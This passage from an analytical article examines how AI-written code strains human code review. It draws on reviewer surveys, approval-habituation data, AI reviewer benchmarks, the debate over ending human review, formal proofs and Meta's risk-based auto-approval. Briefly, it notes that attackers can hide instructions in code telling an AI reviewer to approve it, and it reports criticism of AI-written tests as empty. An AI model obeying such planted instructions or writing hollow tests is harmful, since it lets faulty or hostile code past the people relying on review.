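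One developer told Newman and colleagues that code authors are in a rush and "want an approval, they don't want a review". Others said they hurried their reviews because colleagues had already waited a long time, so long waits can lead to quick approvals.

Targets add to the pressure. One interviewee mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week. Another said leaders think about how fast AI can write code but not about how long people take to review it. If the reviewer at the shop has a target too, he falls behind on it whenever he reads a colleague's change closely, and nobody counts the faults he prevents.

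Usually, nothing bad happens after a reviewer approves a change quickly. Suppose a fault gets through in 3% of the changes he reads carefully and 6% of those he skims, and that somebody notices one fault in five within a month. At 20 approvals a month, he would see no faults in 89% of months if he read carefully and 79% if he skimmed. Over a year, he would see about one and a half more faults by skimming, which he could easily put down to bad luck, so skimming would seem safe from his own experience.

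The other faults surface later. If the reviewer approves a mistake in the gift-card refund code in October, it may do no harm until customers return presents in January. By then several people have edited the same code, and he may never learn that he approved the mistake.

Researchers have the same difficulty. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as AI use grew. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same codebase. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that such checks miss slower damage. The two-week check, for example, would miss a fault that takes three months to appear.

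Responsibility for a change also spreads as more people and tools check it. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that authors now send out whatever the agent produced and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". But the reviewer may assume that the author has tried the change.

Adding a second reviewer can leave more changes unread. Suppose a reviewer who knows he is the only check reads 80% of changes, leaving 20% unread. The team then requires two approvals, and each reviewer, counting on the other, reads only 40%. If they choose independently which changes to read, 36% (0.6 × 0.6) go unread.

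### What reviewers at one large company reported

Newman and colleagues provide the most detailed account of these pressures. They don't name the company they studied, but it appears to be Microsoft, where they worked. They first interviewed 24 developers for about 50 minutes each. They recruited most of them from two large code repositories, starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's reviewers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses.

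Survey respondents reported how often they had certain problems and whether these had become more common since authors began using AI. Only some respondents received each comparison question, so the last two columns are based on about 280 to 320 answers per row.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
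| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The change was merged without their review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The last row shows no statistically significant change, so respondents were much clearer that their own reviews had become shallower than that changes were going through without their review.

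Fifty-six percent of reviewers also said review drained them more than before (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee said "a switch flipped" and he could no longer sit and read line by line. Tiredness gives reviewers a reason to skim even when nobody is rushing them.

In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees said they could safely leave small mistakes to AI tools, while others said they had so many changes to review that they could only look at the top level. The survey question didn't separate these reasons, so the shift could reflect a sensible division of labour or a lack of time.

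The researchers invited 28,130 people, of whom 9% responded and 6% finished the survey. Developers annoyed about AI-written code may have been more likely to respond, though the most overloaded reviewers may not have had time. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI. Nobody measured how thorough their reviews were, so the 47% reflects respondents' own judgement.

The interview and survey results differ on several points. Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back, that authors ignored their comments when revising, and that authors showed less respect for their time. But more survey respondents said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common (32% against 24% for repeated mistakes). Interviewees also criticised AI-written tests as empty, but in the survey, 34% said changes lacked evidence of testing more often and 34% said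 less often.

Newman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from whom they interviewed. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy review loads, and one of the two repositories contains a lot of old code, which agents struggle with. If this is right, the survey averages understate the strain on the people who review the most and so decide on a large share of the changes.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

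*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did, whereas surveys depend on what reviewers notice about themselves. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects in 2025. The paper divides each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal groups (deciles), so the first decile contains everyone's earliest reviews and the tenth their latest.

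| Measure | First decile | Tenth decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%, and the number of words in them fell by slightly more. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

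The 14.5 percentage point rise in approvals is the difference between the two ends of the range. Approvals rose less between the earlier and later halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents deserved more trust. Growing backlogs may have made them take longer and eventually approve. Or they may have started approving out of habit, without much thought. The researchers call this reflexive habituation and think it fits best.

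The paper's main argument is that comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.556). It argues that reviewers who had merely become more trusting would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

This argument is weak because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it. Fewer mistakes by agents would have raised approvals and reduced comments even if every reviewer still read every line. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might read its code less closely, so reduced effort fits the first explanation too.

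In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. So reviewers hadn't just become more lenient toward all changes. They may have become more lenient toward agents, but agents may also have improved, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them.

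The researchers offer two reasons to doubt that better code explains the rise in approvals. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so they probably hadn't become simpler. And among people who reviewed pull requests from several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of the agents (9 to 10 points), which would be surprising if only one agent had improved. But the companies behind these agents all updated them in 2025, so the agents may have improved together.

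Yu and colleagues also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the date, and found that experience predicted approval better. But for any one reviewer, the number of past reviews rises with the date, so the two are hard to tell apart.

The longer delays are also hard to interpret. The 13.5 hours include the time a pull request spent waiting, and GitHub doesn't record how long the reviewer spent reading it. The delays are consistent with a growing backlog, but a review that arrives after 13 hours may have taken two minutes or an hour.

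The study's biggest gap is the lack of any measure of whether the code got better. Suppose 30% of agents' changes were ready to merge in January and 45% were ready by July. A reviewer whose approval rate rose by 15 points would be doing the job well. If the code hadn't improved, the same rise would mean the reviewer was letting more bad changes through. To find out, researchers could ask other experts to review a sample of early and late approvals without telling them which were which.

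### Very large changes and changes nobody reviews

If reviewers are reading less, the effect should be easiest to see in the largest changes, which ought to take longest to review. The software company Salesforce reported this effect in January 2026 in *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati. The amount of code had grown by about 30%, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and review delays rose each quarter, but the time spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off and in some cases fell.

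The two engineers conclude that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with these changes. Reviewers may not have had time. At Fagan's preparation rate of 125 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change would take eight hours, which few reviewers could spare even once a week. Review time may also have fallen because the largest changes had come to include more repetitive code that needs little reading. The article gives no figures for the fall, and it introduces an AI review tool that Salesforce built in response, so its account is best treated as a plausible observation by people close to the data.

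Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers far more teams, using two years of records from 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, compared each team's two quarters with the least AI use to its two quarters with the most. Teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, human or AI, in the quarters with the most AI use.

This figure is less dramatic than it sounds because developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests each. If both figures describe the same teams, the share merged without review rose by only about 13%. Faros doesn't give the starting share, and a rise from 10% of merges to 11.3% would matter much more than one from 1% to 1.13%, though both are 13% increases.

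Other figures in the report suggest that reviewers were busier. The median time in review was more than five times as long, and each pull request received 25% more comments. But pull requests were 51% larger, so comments per line fell by about 17%. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI also rose from zero to a quarter, and Faros counted AI comments together with people's.

Faros links heavy AI use to worse software, reporting 57.9% more incidents a month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. For both figures to hold in a single team, its number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half, which conflicts with the increase in merges. The averages may cover different teams, or a few extreme teams may dominate them. The report also has no comparison group, and Faros included only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed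 the same. The report is reasonable evidence that more changes now bypass review, but weak evidence about how much harm this does.

### Patent examiners with less time

These studies can't show that having less time causes reviewers to approve more, because teams with less time for each change also differ in other ways. Better causal evidence comes from research Naito cites on patent examiners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied examiners at the US Patent Office, who search earlier patents and publications for anything similar to an invention to decide whether it is new enough to deserve a patent.

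The patent office sets the hours an examiner should spend on each application and cuts them with most promotions. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest. For simple tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners don't get easier cases.

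Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million decisions by about 9,000 patent examiners, comparing each examiner's decisions at different grades. Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, and their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest. After the researchers accounted for years of experience, the difference was 10.3 points.

Promotion changes more than the hours an examiner gets per application, but several details suggest that having less time raises grant rates. Grant rates jumped at promotions that reduced the hours, then eventually fell gradually while examiners stayed at the same grade. Pay rises within a grade, which didn't affect the hours, caused no similar jumps. Promotions to the top grades also reduced supervision, but grant rates rose at the lower promotions too, where supervision stayed the same.

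When they had less time, the examiners also found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. They rejected applications for obviousness less often. Those rejections take especially long because an examiner has to combine several earlier sources to show that the invention was an obvious next step. The patents they granted were also less likely to get through the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at the lowest grade, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

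A shortage of time leads examiners to grant more patents because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. In code review, too, an objection takes more work than an approval. But a reviewer who can't find a fault has no legal duty to approve, and can leave the change waiting or ask someone else. A team can also revert a bad change within minutes, while an invalid patent may last for years. The study is good evidence that giving experts less time to check can lead to more approvals and worse ones, but its percentages don't apply to software.

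### When review slows and when it thins

The company data from Chen and Stratton seem to show closer inspection, with more comments on each pull request and nearly twice the share sent back for corrections. Reviewers were therefore not approving everything unread. But company-wide averages can hide opposite changes, since some pull requests may get more attention while others get none.

This happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. They separated reviews with at least one human comment from silent approvals, which had none. The last two columns of the table show approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company had before its order to double output. The total later roughly tripled.

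| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The later shares add up to slightly more than 100% because they are rounded. The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month. But the number of pull requests grew much faster, and most of the additional ones got a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

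The table is only a rough guide to inspection, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or leave a comment that is trivial. Still, if reviewers had read twice as many changes carefully, they would probably have commented on some of the extra ones.

Changes that reviewers discussed took longer. Once a person had started reviewing, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size and drew about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the reviewers were more engaged, not that the code was worse. Reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

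The average number of comments can therefore rise while more changes go unread. If 39 of 100 pull requests get five comments each, the average is about two. If only 21 get comments, but twelve each, the average rises to 2.5 even though about half as many pull requests were discussed. Chen and Stratton's figures don't show whether this happened at their companies. The large rise in changes sent back suggests that many reviewers there were still reading properly.

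Whether reviewers slow down or inspect less depends partly on whether they are allowed to fall behind. Patent examiners have quotas that the office checks every two weeks, so they can't spend much more time on a difficult application without missing them, and the lack of time leads them to grant more patents. Volunteers on an open-source project usually have no quota and can let changes wait. At He's company, the target was for merged changes, and a growing share of changes could merge without human review, so developers didn't have to wait for the slow reviews.

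Within a team, how closely a reviewer inspects a change also depends on what they see first. Reviewers still comment on a change with an obvious problem and ask for a second version, which takes time, but they can easily approve a change quickly if it passes its tests and reads well, even if it contains a subtle mistake.

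## What AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs can take over

AI reviewers don't get tired, and the best ones now find most of the bugs in benchmarks built from real pull requests. They still miss many, and people may read less carefully once an AI reviewer has approved a change. Machine-checked proofs can rule out some kinds of fault, but only if somebody states exactly what the code should do.

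### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a coding agent told to find problems in code instead of writing it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ten models did when they reviewed pull requests. Each agent received the pull request's title, description and changed lines, and a copy of the codebase. It usually started with the change and the project's history, then opened related files and searched for other code that the change might affect. Reading and searching made up 75% of the agents' steps, and running code only 8%. At the online shop, an agent might find that the refund page uses the changed tax function, then read the code to work out whether refunds are still correct.

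The agent lists the problems it suspects, ranked by severity. In this study, the standard instructions were to report only important problems. Some systems add a step in which the model criticises and revises its own review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that, with this step, all four models tested caught more known defects and a larger share of their comments were useful.

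*CR-Bench* (2026), the earlier version of that work, describes a trade-off in filtering. A reviewer that reports only what it is sure of may miss serious defects, while one that reports every suspicion gives developers too much to read. Yang and colleagues asked for longer lists of findings. On bugs that human reviewers had also caught, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 to 4.4 findings per change, and the share of those bugs that appeared in its top five findings rose from 70% to 75.5%. The newer Claude Opus 5 already listed about six findings per change and gained almost nothing from listing more.

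### How many bugs they find

Yang and colleagues built their main test from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were found later. The researchers didn't tell the agents there was a bug to find.

Claude Opus 5 did best. Its top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, found 47.7%. An Opus 5 review took just under ten minutes on average and cost about $3. Results like these go out of date quickly, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

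Other benchmarks give lower figures. The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found only about a third of known defects, but those systems used older models, and all the defects had escaped human review. Claude Opus 4.6 found 36% of the escaped bugs in the other study, so the two benchmarks give similar results for such bugs even though their headline results differ. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That measure excludes any real problems that the AI found and the human reviewers missed.

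Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the right file. Yang and colleagues found that six large models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that can't be recognised from the changed lines alone.

This may be one reason why performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. But the researchers calculate that this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen the public projects during training, perhaps including the later fixes, which would inflate the open-source results.

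### False alarms and ignored comments

The 1,000-change test is scored on finding one known bug in each change, so it doesn't show how many of the other findings were wrong. At about six findings per change, a team with ten changes a day would have about sixty to check.

Pereira and colleagues used other AI models to judge how many review comments were useful. The models rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but Gemini found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer can therefore seem helpful in daily use while missing most defects. The 78% figure is approximate, because three expert developers who labelled a sample of comments from another system often disagreed with one another.

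False alarms do more harm if an AI reviewer can block a merge. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and the reviewer objects to 72% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would block 72 faulty ones and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its objections would be mistaken.

Newman and colleagues asked developers how often they ran into problems with AI review. The table shows the share who had each problem at least half the time.

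| Problem with AI review | At least half the time |
|---|---|
| Comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Authors didn't engage with comments | 45% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |

Among respondents, 89% had checked whether AI comments were valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 51% had endorsed useful ones. One interviewee described comments that sounded sensible but were wrong, and said authors sometimes followed them and introduced new problems.

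Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the AI reviewer's comments. But pull requests took longer to close on average, so useful comments don't necessarily speed up review.

### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some faults are hard for everyone to see, so the misses are usually correlated. The general formula is

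missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 20% and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

AI reviewers can make the same mistake even when different companies built them. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what the change's description and a code comment said it should. Every model that Yang and colleagues examined still endorsed the code.

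Combining several AI reviews found only slightly more bugs than a single review. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 68%, at more than three times the cost. Combining reviews from three different models gave 66.8%, less than the 70% that one of those models had found by itself. If the reviews had missed bugs independently of one another, either combination would have found about 96%. Much of the shortfall is probably because the reviews missed the same bugs, but the agent that merged them may also have thrown out correct findings.

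People and AI reviewers overlap less in the bugs they miss. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, a correlation of only about 0.17. Together, the model and the human reviewers found 82.1% of the bugs in the sample. People were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at noticing severe bugs. The estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it depends on the researchers drawing half of the sample from bugs that people had caught and half from bugs they had missed.

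It also combines AI reviews with reviews that people had done earlier, without seeing the AI's findings. A reviewer who knows that the AI has approved a change may not try as hard. Suppose the AI misses 20% of faults and a careful person misses 40%, independently. Together they miss 8%. If the person relaxes after the AI's approval and misses 90% of the faults the AI missed, the pair misses 18%. That is still better than the person alone, but the human review lowers the AI's 20% miss rate by only two percentage points instead of twelve.

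The 90% figure is illustrative, but the concern is common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents reported helpful strategies for other serious problems with AI review, but not for this one. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

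### Whether AI review has made it easier to keep up

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with changes than those who didn't. The survey also asked how often developers used AI for review, and whether and how often they saw AI comments on changes they were reviewing. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty, either at the time of the survey or compared with the period before AI-assisted coding.

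AI review may still save time despite this result, because developers with more reviewing to do may be more likely to use it. One interviewee built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose developers with five hours of reviewing a week don't use AI, while those with twelve hours use it and save three. The second group still has nine hours of reviewing and will report more difficulty, although AI has cut its work by a quarter. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey also had few people to compare users with.

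Of the respondents asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made reviews faster and 11% said slower. But people can misjudge their own speed. Bhati cites a trial by METR in early 2025 in which developers expected AI tools to speed up their coding but took 19% longer with them. Those tools are now old, but a similar trial of AI review would measure its effect better than a survey.

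LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers and their managers, surveyed 377 people about how their companies combine AI and human review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and stands to benefit from this finding.

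In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood its intent without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. The 47% figure doesn't distinguish between an agent rereading its own work and a fresh copy of the agent reviewing it with different instructions. A fresh copy wouldn't be committed to the earlier reasoning, but it would probably miss many of the same problems.

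### The argument for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues for giving AI reviewers much more authority. He starts from the premise that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing a consistent style and writing explanations that keep colleagues informed. As evidence, he cites agents fixing more than 80% of the faults in a well-known benchmark, and studies in which AI comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers.

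The benchmark is weak support because it counts any fix that passes the tests as a success, and METR found that maintainers wouldn't merge about half of those fixes. The newer results from Yang and colleagues support him better on finding serious bugs, but not on maintainability.

He then argues that having people review everything agents write won't work. Reviewers can't reliably see subtle errors in plausible code, so they approve it as a formality, and the queue grows as agents get faster. The longer waits and approvals without comment at companies that adopted AI fit this account. But the weaknesses of human review don't show that AI review is good enough to replace it.

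His remaining premise is that as agents find more bugs, fewer are left for people to catch, while an hour of a reviewer's time costs as much as before. He thinks human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth.

A rough calculation, which ignores every purpose of review except catching bugs, shows when that might be true. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a bug. At the rates in the study by Yang and colleagues, the best agent would catch about 7.2 of them, and the agent and a person together about 8.2. If each human review takes 40 minutes, as it typically did at Google, the team spends 67 hours reviewing all 100 changes to catch one more bug. That time is well spent if the bug would charge thousands of customers the wrong tax, but not if it is a misplaced button.

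Monperrus's conclusion is less sweeping than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Agents would approve the rest, as Meta already allows for some low-risk changes.

Newman and colleagues quote a rule that StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They say OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement. Yang and colleagues call such development "lights-off", after factories that run without workers, and think the evidence supports it only for narrow changes in which a mistake would do little harm. Newman and colleagues note that the evidence on both sides of this debate comes largely from vendors, standards bodies and anecdotes.

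### Objections and replies

An AI reviewer can miss a fault and approve the change without any sign of doubt. To guard against this, Monperrus recommends requiring several independent agents to agree, and training them to report when they are unsure. The small gains from combining reviews suggest that extra agents may not help much. Requiring unanimity also increases false alarms. If three agents each wrongly and independently object to 10% of sound changes, together they will hold up about 27% of them. Training agents to express doubt would help only when something seems wrong to them, and nothing seemed wrong to them in the Selenium case.

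Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same security flaws it tends to write. He would give security reviews to models that specialise in them. That would not address other errors the models share, such as a misunderstanding of the shop's tax rules. For risky changes, Bhati suggests combining different kinds of evidence, including human-written tests, approval from the code's owner, and a trial release to a few users. A trial release can reveal a mistake that every model missed.

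An attacker could also hide instructions in the code that tell an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. The danger is greatest for open-source projects that accept changes from strangers.

AI reviewers may also lack information about what a change is for. An agent can confirm that the gift-card code does what its description says. But if the finance department has agreed to treat some gift cards differently from next month, the agent can't take that into account unless somebody has written it down where the agent can find it. Monperrus replies that teams should settle design questions in documents and separate design reviews, and that human reviewers mostly comment on surface problems anyway.

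In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change. One manager had his team submit the design and the code for review together. If this practice becomes common, removing human review would also remove the step where someone questions the design.

On accountability, Monperrus argues that companies should consider ethical questions when they set requirements and monitor software after release, and that they can govern AI approval like any other automatic check. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said that if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, the person who requested the change is accountable. Only 14% chose the person who approved it. Responsibility can therefore stay with an author even if no second person reviews her work. But if she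 hasn't read the change either, she is responsible for code that nobody at the company understands.

Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which people learn from one another, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it. One of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to let his review agent do the whole job because, he said, review was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

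### Proofs that a program can check

Tests can't try every possible input. A basket of ten items, each with 1,000 possible prices, has 10^30 combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the code must do. At the shop, it might require the tax on any basket to equal the sum of the taxes on its items.

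Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, describes how Claude turned these tests into specifications. For example, a test that a library doesn't crash on a million inputs becomes a requirement that it never crash on any input within stated limits. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library.

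A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. It rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, so people don't have to read Claude's reasoning or trust it. The proofs were too long for people to read in full. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

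With a proof like this, a reviewer can read the specification instead of the code, which can save a lot of time when the specification is short. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. The main requirement in the specification is that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. Someone who knows the product can judge that requirement without following the code. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less capable.

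But a specification can be wrong or incomplete. Rocq would accept a proof that the original checkout met the shop's tax rule, even though it wrongly taxed gift cards, because the rule only requires the checkout to add up the taxes correctly and nobody had specified that gift cards are exempt. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software. Proofs that a library won't crash don't show that it gives the right answers.

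A proof may also describe something slightly different from the software people run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's code into Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. But Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, warn that a proof about a model of the code doesn't show that the code itself is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

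Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of this problem by working on compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. Their proofs still assume a simplified version of Linux and cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor. The software that a proof relies on can also have faults. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's own supporting code.

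People save the most effort when one specification covers many changes. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that for some kinds of task, such as translating programs from one language to another, people can define what counts as correct once instead of checking each codebase separately. The rule for translation might be that the new program must behave exactly like the old one. The same rule would suit refactoring, where reviewers were especially reluctant to accept AI-written changes based on passing tests. A new feature has no earlier version to match, so someone still has to decide what it should do and check that the specification matches that decision.

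## Sorting changes by risk

A team that can't read every change closely will let less harm through if it spends its review hours on the changes that could do the most harm than if it gives every change the same time. Several companies now sort changes this way and let software approve the ones it rates as low-risk. The gain depends on the accuracy of those ratings, and a team that stops reading changes rated low-risk may not notice when the ratings are wrong.

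### Three hours for three changes

The expected loss from a change is the chance that it contains a fault multiplied by the harm the fault would do. Suppose three changes are waiting at the online shop. A switch to a new payment provider has an expected loss of 100, a redesign of the order history page 10, and an update to the help page 1. Suppose too that each hour of reading removes about 63% of the loss that remains, so that

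remaining loss = expected loss × e^(−hours)

The reviewers have three hours in all.

| Plan | Payment | Order history | Help page | Total remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 h | 0 h | 0 h | 111 |
| Equal time | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 40.8 |
| Time by risk | 2.65 h | 0.35 h | 0 h | 15.1 |
| Time by risk, payment and help page scores swapped | 0 h | 0.35 h | 2.65 h | 107.1 |

The best plan is for the reviewers to spend each minute on whichever change has the most expected loss remaining. They read only the payment change for 2.3 hours, until its expected loss falls to 10, and then divide the last 42 minutes between it and the order history page. Both end with an expected loss of about 7, so the reviewers never read the help page, whose expected loss is 1.

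If someone mistakenly swaps the risk scores of the payment and help page changes, three hours of review achieve almost nothing. On average, sorting by risk beats giving each change equal time only if such swaps happen less than 28% of the time.

A team that knows its scores are unreliable should spread its time more evenly. If this swap happens one time in five, the best plan gives the seemingly harmless change about 48 minutes. That leaves an average loss of 28.2, compared with 33.5 if the team trusts the scores completely.

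### What a risk score can predict

Meta built its Diff Risk Score to relax code freezes, periods such as the week of Black Friday when it barred changes to avoid outages. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score works. The version in use at the time was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that combined about a dozen facts about a change, including how many files it touched, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident, and how many changes its author had already merged. The researchers also trained a language model on the titles, test plans and code of past changes, each with a label showing whether it had caused a serious incident. This model's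 score for a new change is the probability it gives to the "incident" label.

They tested both versions on about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, with 305 incidents, or about one for every 600 changes. The table shows the share of those incidents that came from the lowest-scoring changes.

| Changes with the lowest scores | Share of incidents, regression | Share of incidents, language model |
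|---|---|---|
| Safest 50% | 15.4% | 11.5% |
| Safest 90% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| Safest 95% | 81.3% | 73.8% |

If a company used the language model to rank changes by risk and left the safest 90% unread instead of the safest 50%, it would have less than twice as many unread changes, but they would cause five times as many incidents. Even among the 5% ranked riskiest, fewer than one change in a hundred caused an incident. A high risk score is therefore a reason to read a change closely, but weak evidence that the change is faulty.

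These changes had all been through Meta's normal process, which includes review by a colleague. The score therefore predicts which faults get past reviewers, and may not predict which faults would occur without review. If reviewers reliably corrected one kind of mistake, changes prone to it would look safe in the records but might cause incidents once nobody reviewed them.

The size of a change may be a poor guide to its risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a similar system built at Amazon's Prime Video. The best model found 83% of risky changes on average across Prime Video's data and a public dataset. The complexity of the code's structure predicted risk much better than the numbers of lines added and deleted, which were noisy predictors.

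### How RADAR approves a change

Meta now uses the score in RADAR, a system that can merge a change without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) say in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the company built it because reviewers were falling behind, after the amount of code per change doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by half.

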